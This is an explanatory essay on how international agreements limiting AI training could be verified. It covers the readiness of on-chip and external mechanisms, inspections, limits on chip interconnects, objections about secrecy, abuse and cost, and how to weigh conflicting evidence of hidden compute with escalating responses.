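Researchers agree more widely that much of the hardware isn't ready. Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness, based on published research. Of the six meant mainly for verification, only physical inspection was ready for use. Counters built into chips to record their operations would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. Harack and colleagues estimate that devices outside the chips could take as little as several months to design, build and install. That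 looks optimistic, since the gateway that hashes a data centre's traffic has so far run only as a slow software simulation.

Scher and Thiergart propose using physical access in place of missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links between them but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry the text of questions and answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see the company's code.

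New training methods may weaken this limit. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, although it was unclear whether these methods could keep up with the most advanced models. Inspections also take a lot of labour, which becomes a bigger problem if training spreads over many small sites.

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this problem will get worse. They suppose that training across many sites will lose little efficiency and that better algorithms will let developers do much more with the same chips. They also suppose that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even this work. They still expect that a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI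 in weapons, because an inspection could reveal military secrets and the owner could change the software afterwards.

### Objections on secrecy, abuse and cost

A rival could check a state's most valuable computer systems without seeing the data, because a trusted cluster could run the tests and release only a pass or a fail. This is the usual reply to the most immediate objection, that no state would open those systems to a rival. Releasing even a few kilobytes would carry some risk, because an important algorithm might fit into that space. For military work, Harack and colleagues suggest allowing a delay before the check, because the information may be less sensitive by then. They also advise states not to put AI data centres next to secret military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing the equipment.

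Verification equipment could also give its controllers too much power. A government that can remotely disable chips could use that ability against political opponents or countries that depend on imported chips. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action and would limit monitoring to very large computing projects. Ansari notes that nobody has designed a system of shared control in detail. States could avoid much of the problem by choosing mechanisms that detect violations but can't disable chips.

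Cost depends heavily on the layer. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors would avoid the need to replace chips, but precise measurements might require one sensor for every chip. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would cost far less.

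### When channels disagree

Suppose a power meter shows that a data centre used more energy than its declared work should need, while every rerun matches the declaration. Both results can be correct, because the extra energy may come from work the company didn't declare. Before comparing channels, the verifier should check that they test the same subgoal.

A high energy reading at a data centre could come from hidden work, but also from a faulty cooling system or a badly calibrated meter. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of data centres hide work, and that the meter flags 80% of those and 5% of honest ones. A flag then raises the probability of hidden work from 2% to about 25%, which justifies asking questions but not imposing a penalty.

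Baker and colleagues recommend a series of increasingly demanding responses:

1. Ask the state to explain the result. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle such questions, as in some arms control agreements.
2. Investigate the particular site or activity more closely, with additional reruns, inspections and interviews.
3. Ask for wider access. Tests could release more information than a pass or fail, more of the state's own employees could examine its declaration, and in the end the verifier's staff might read the code.
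4. In an extreme case, ask the state to switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation.

A closer investigation might find evidence that is ten times as likely if there is hidden work as if there is none. If that evidence were independent of the meter's errors, the probability of hidden work in the example would rise from 25% to about 77%. A second independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 97%. If inspectors instead found a broken cooling system that explained the extra energy, the probability would fall sharply. The IAEA responds to some unclear results by remeasuring a facility's entire stock of nuclear material. This is slow and expensive, so operators also have a reason to keep good records.

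A state could try to exploit this patience by committing many small, ambiguous violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that partial penalties could deter this, even if no single case is certain. Honest states would sometimes face these penalties too, so the verifier should first rule out ordinary faults.

A state's refusal to cooperate is itself evidence. The state may have good reasons to protect a secret, but if it rejects every method of checking that would keep the secret safe, innocent explanations become less likely. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal a breach. The state would then have broken the agreement even if it had hidden no work.

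Even clear evidence of hidden work may not show who was responsible. A customer might have misled the cloud company that rented out the chips, or a company might have acted without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they discover. If one of them fails to report a violation it should have noticed, that suggests it was involved.
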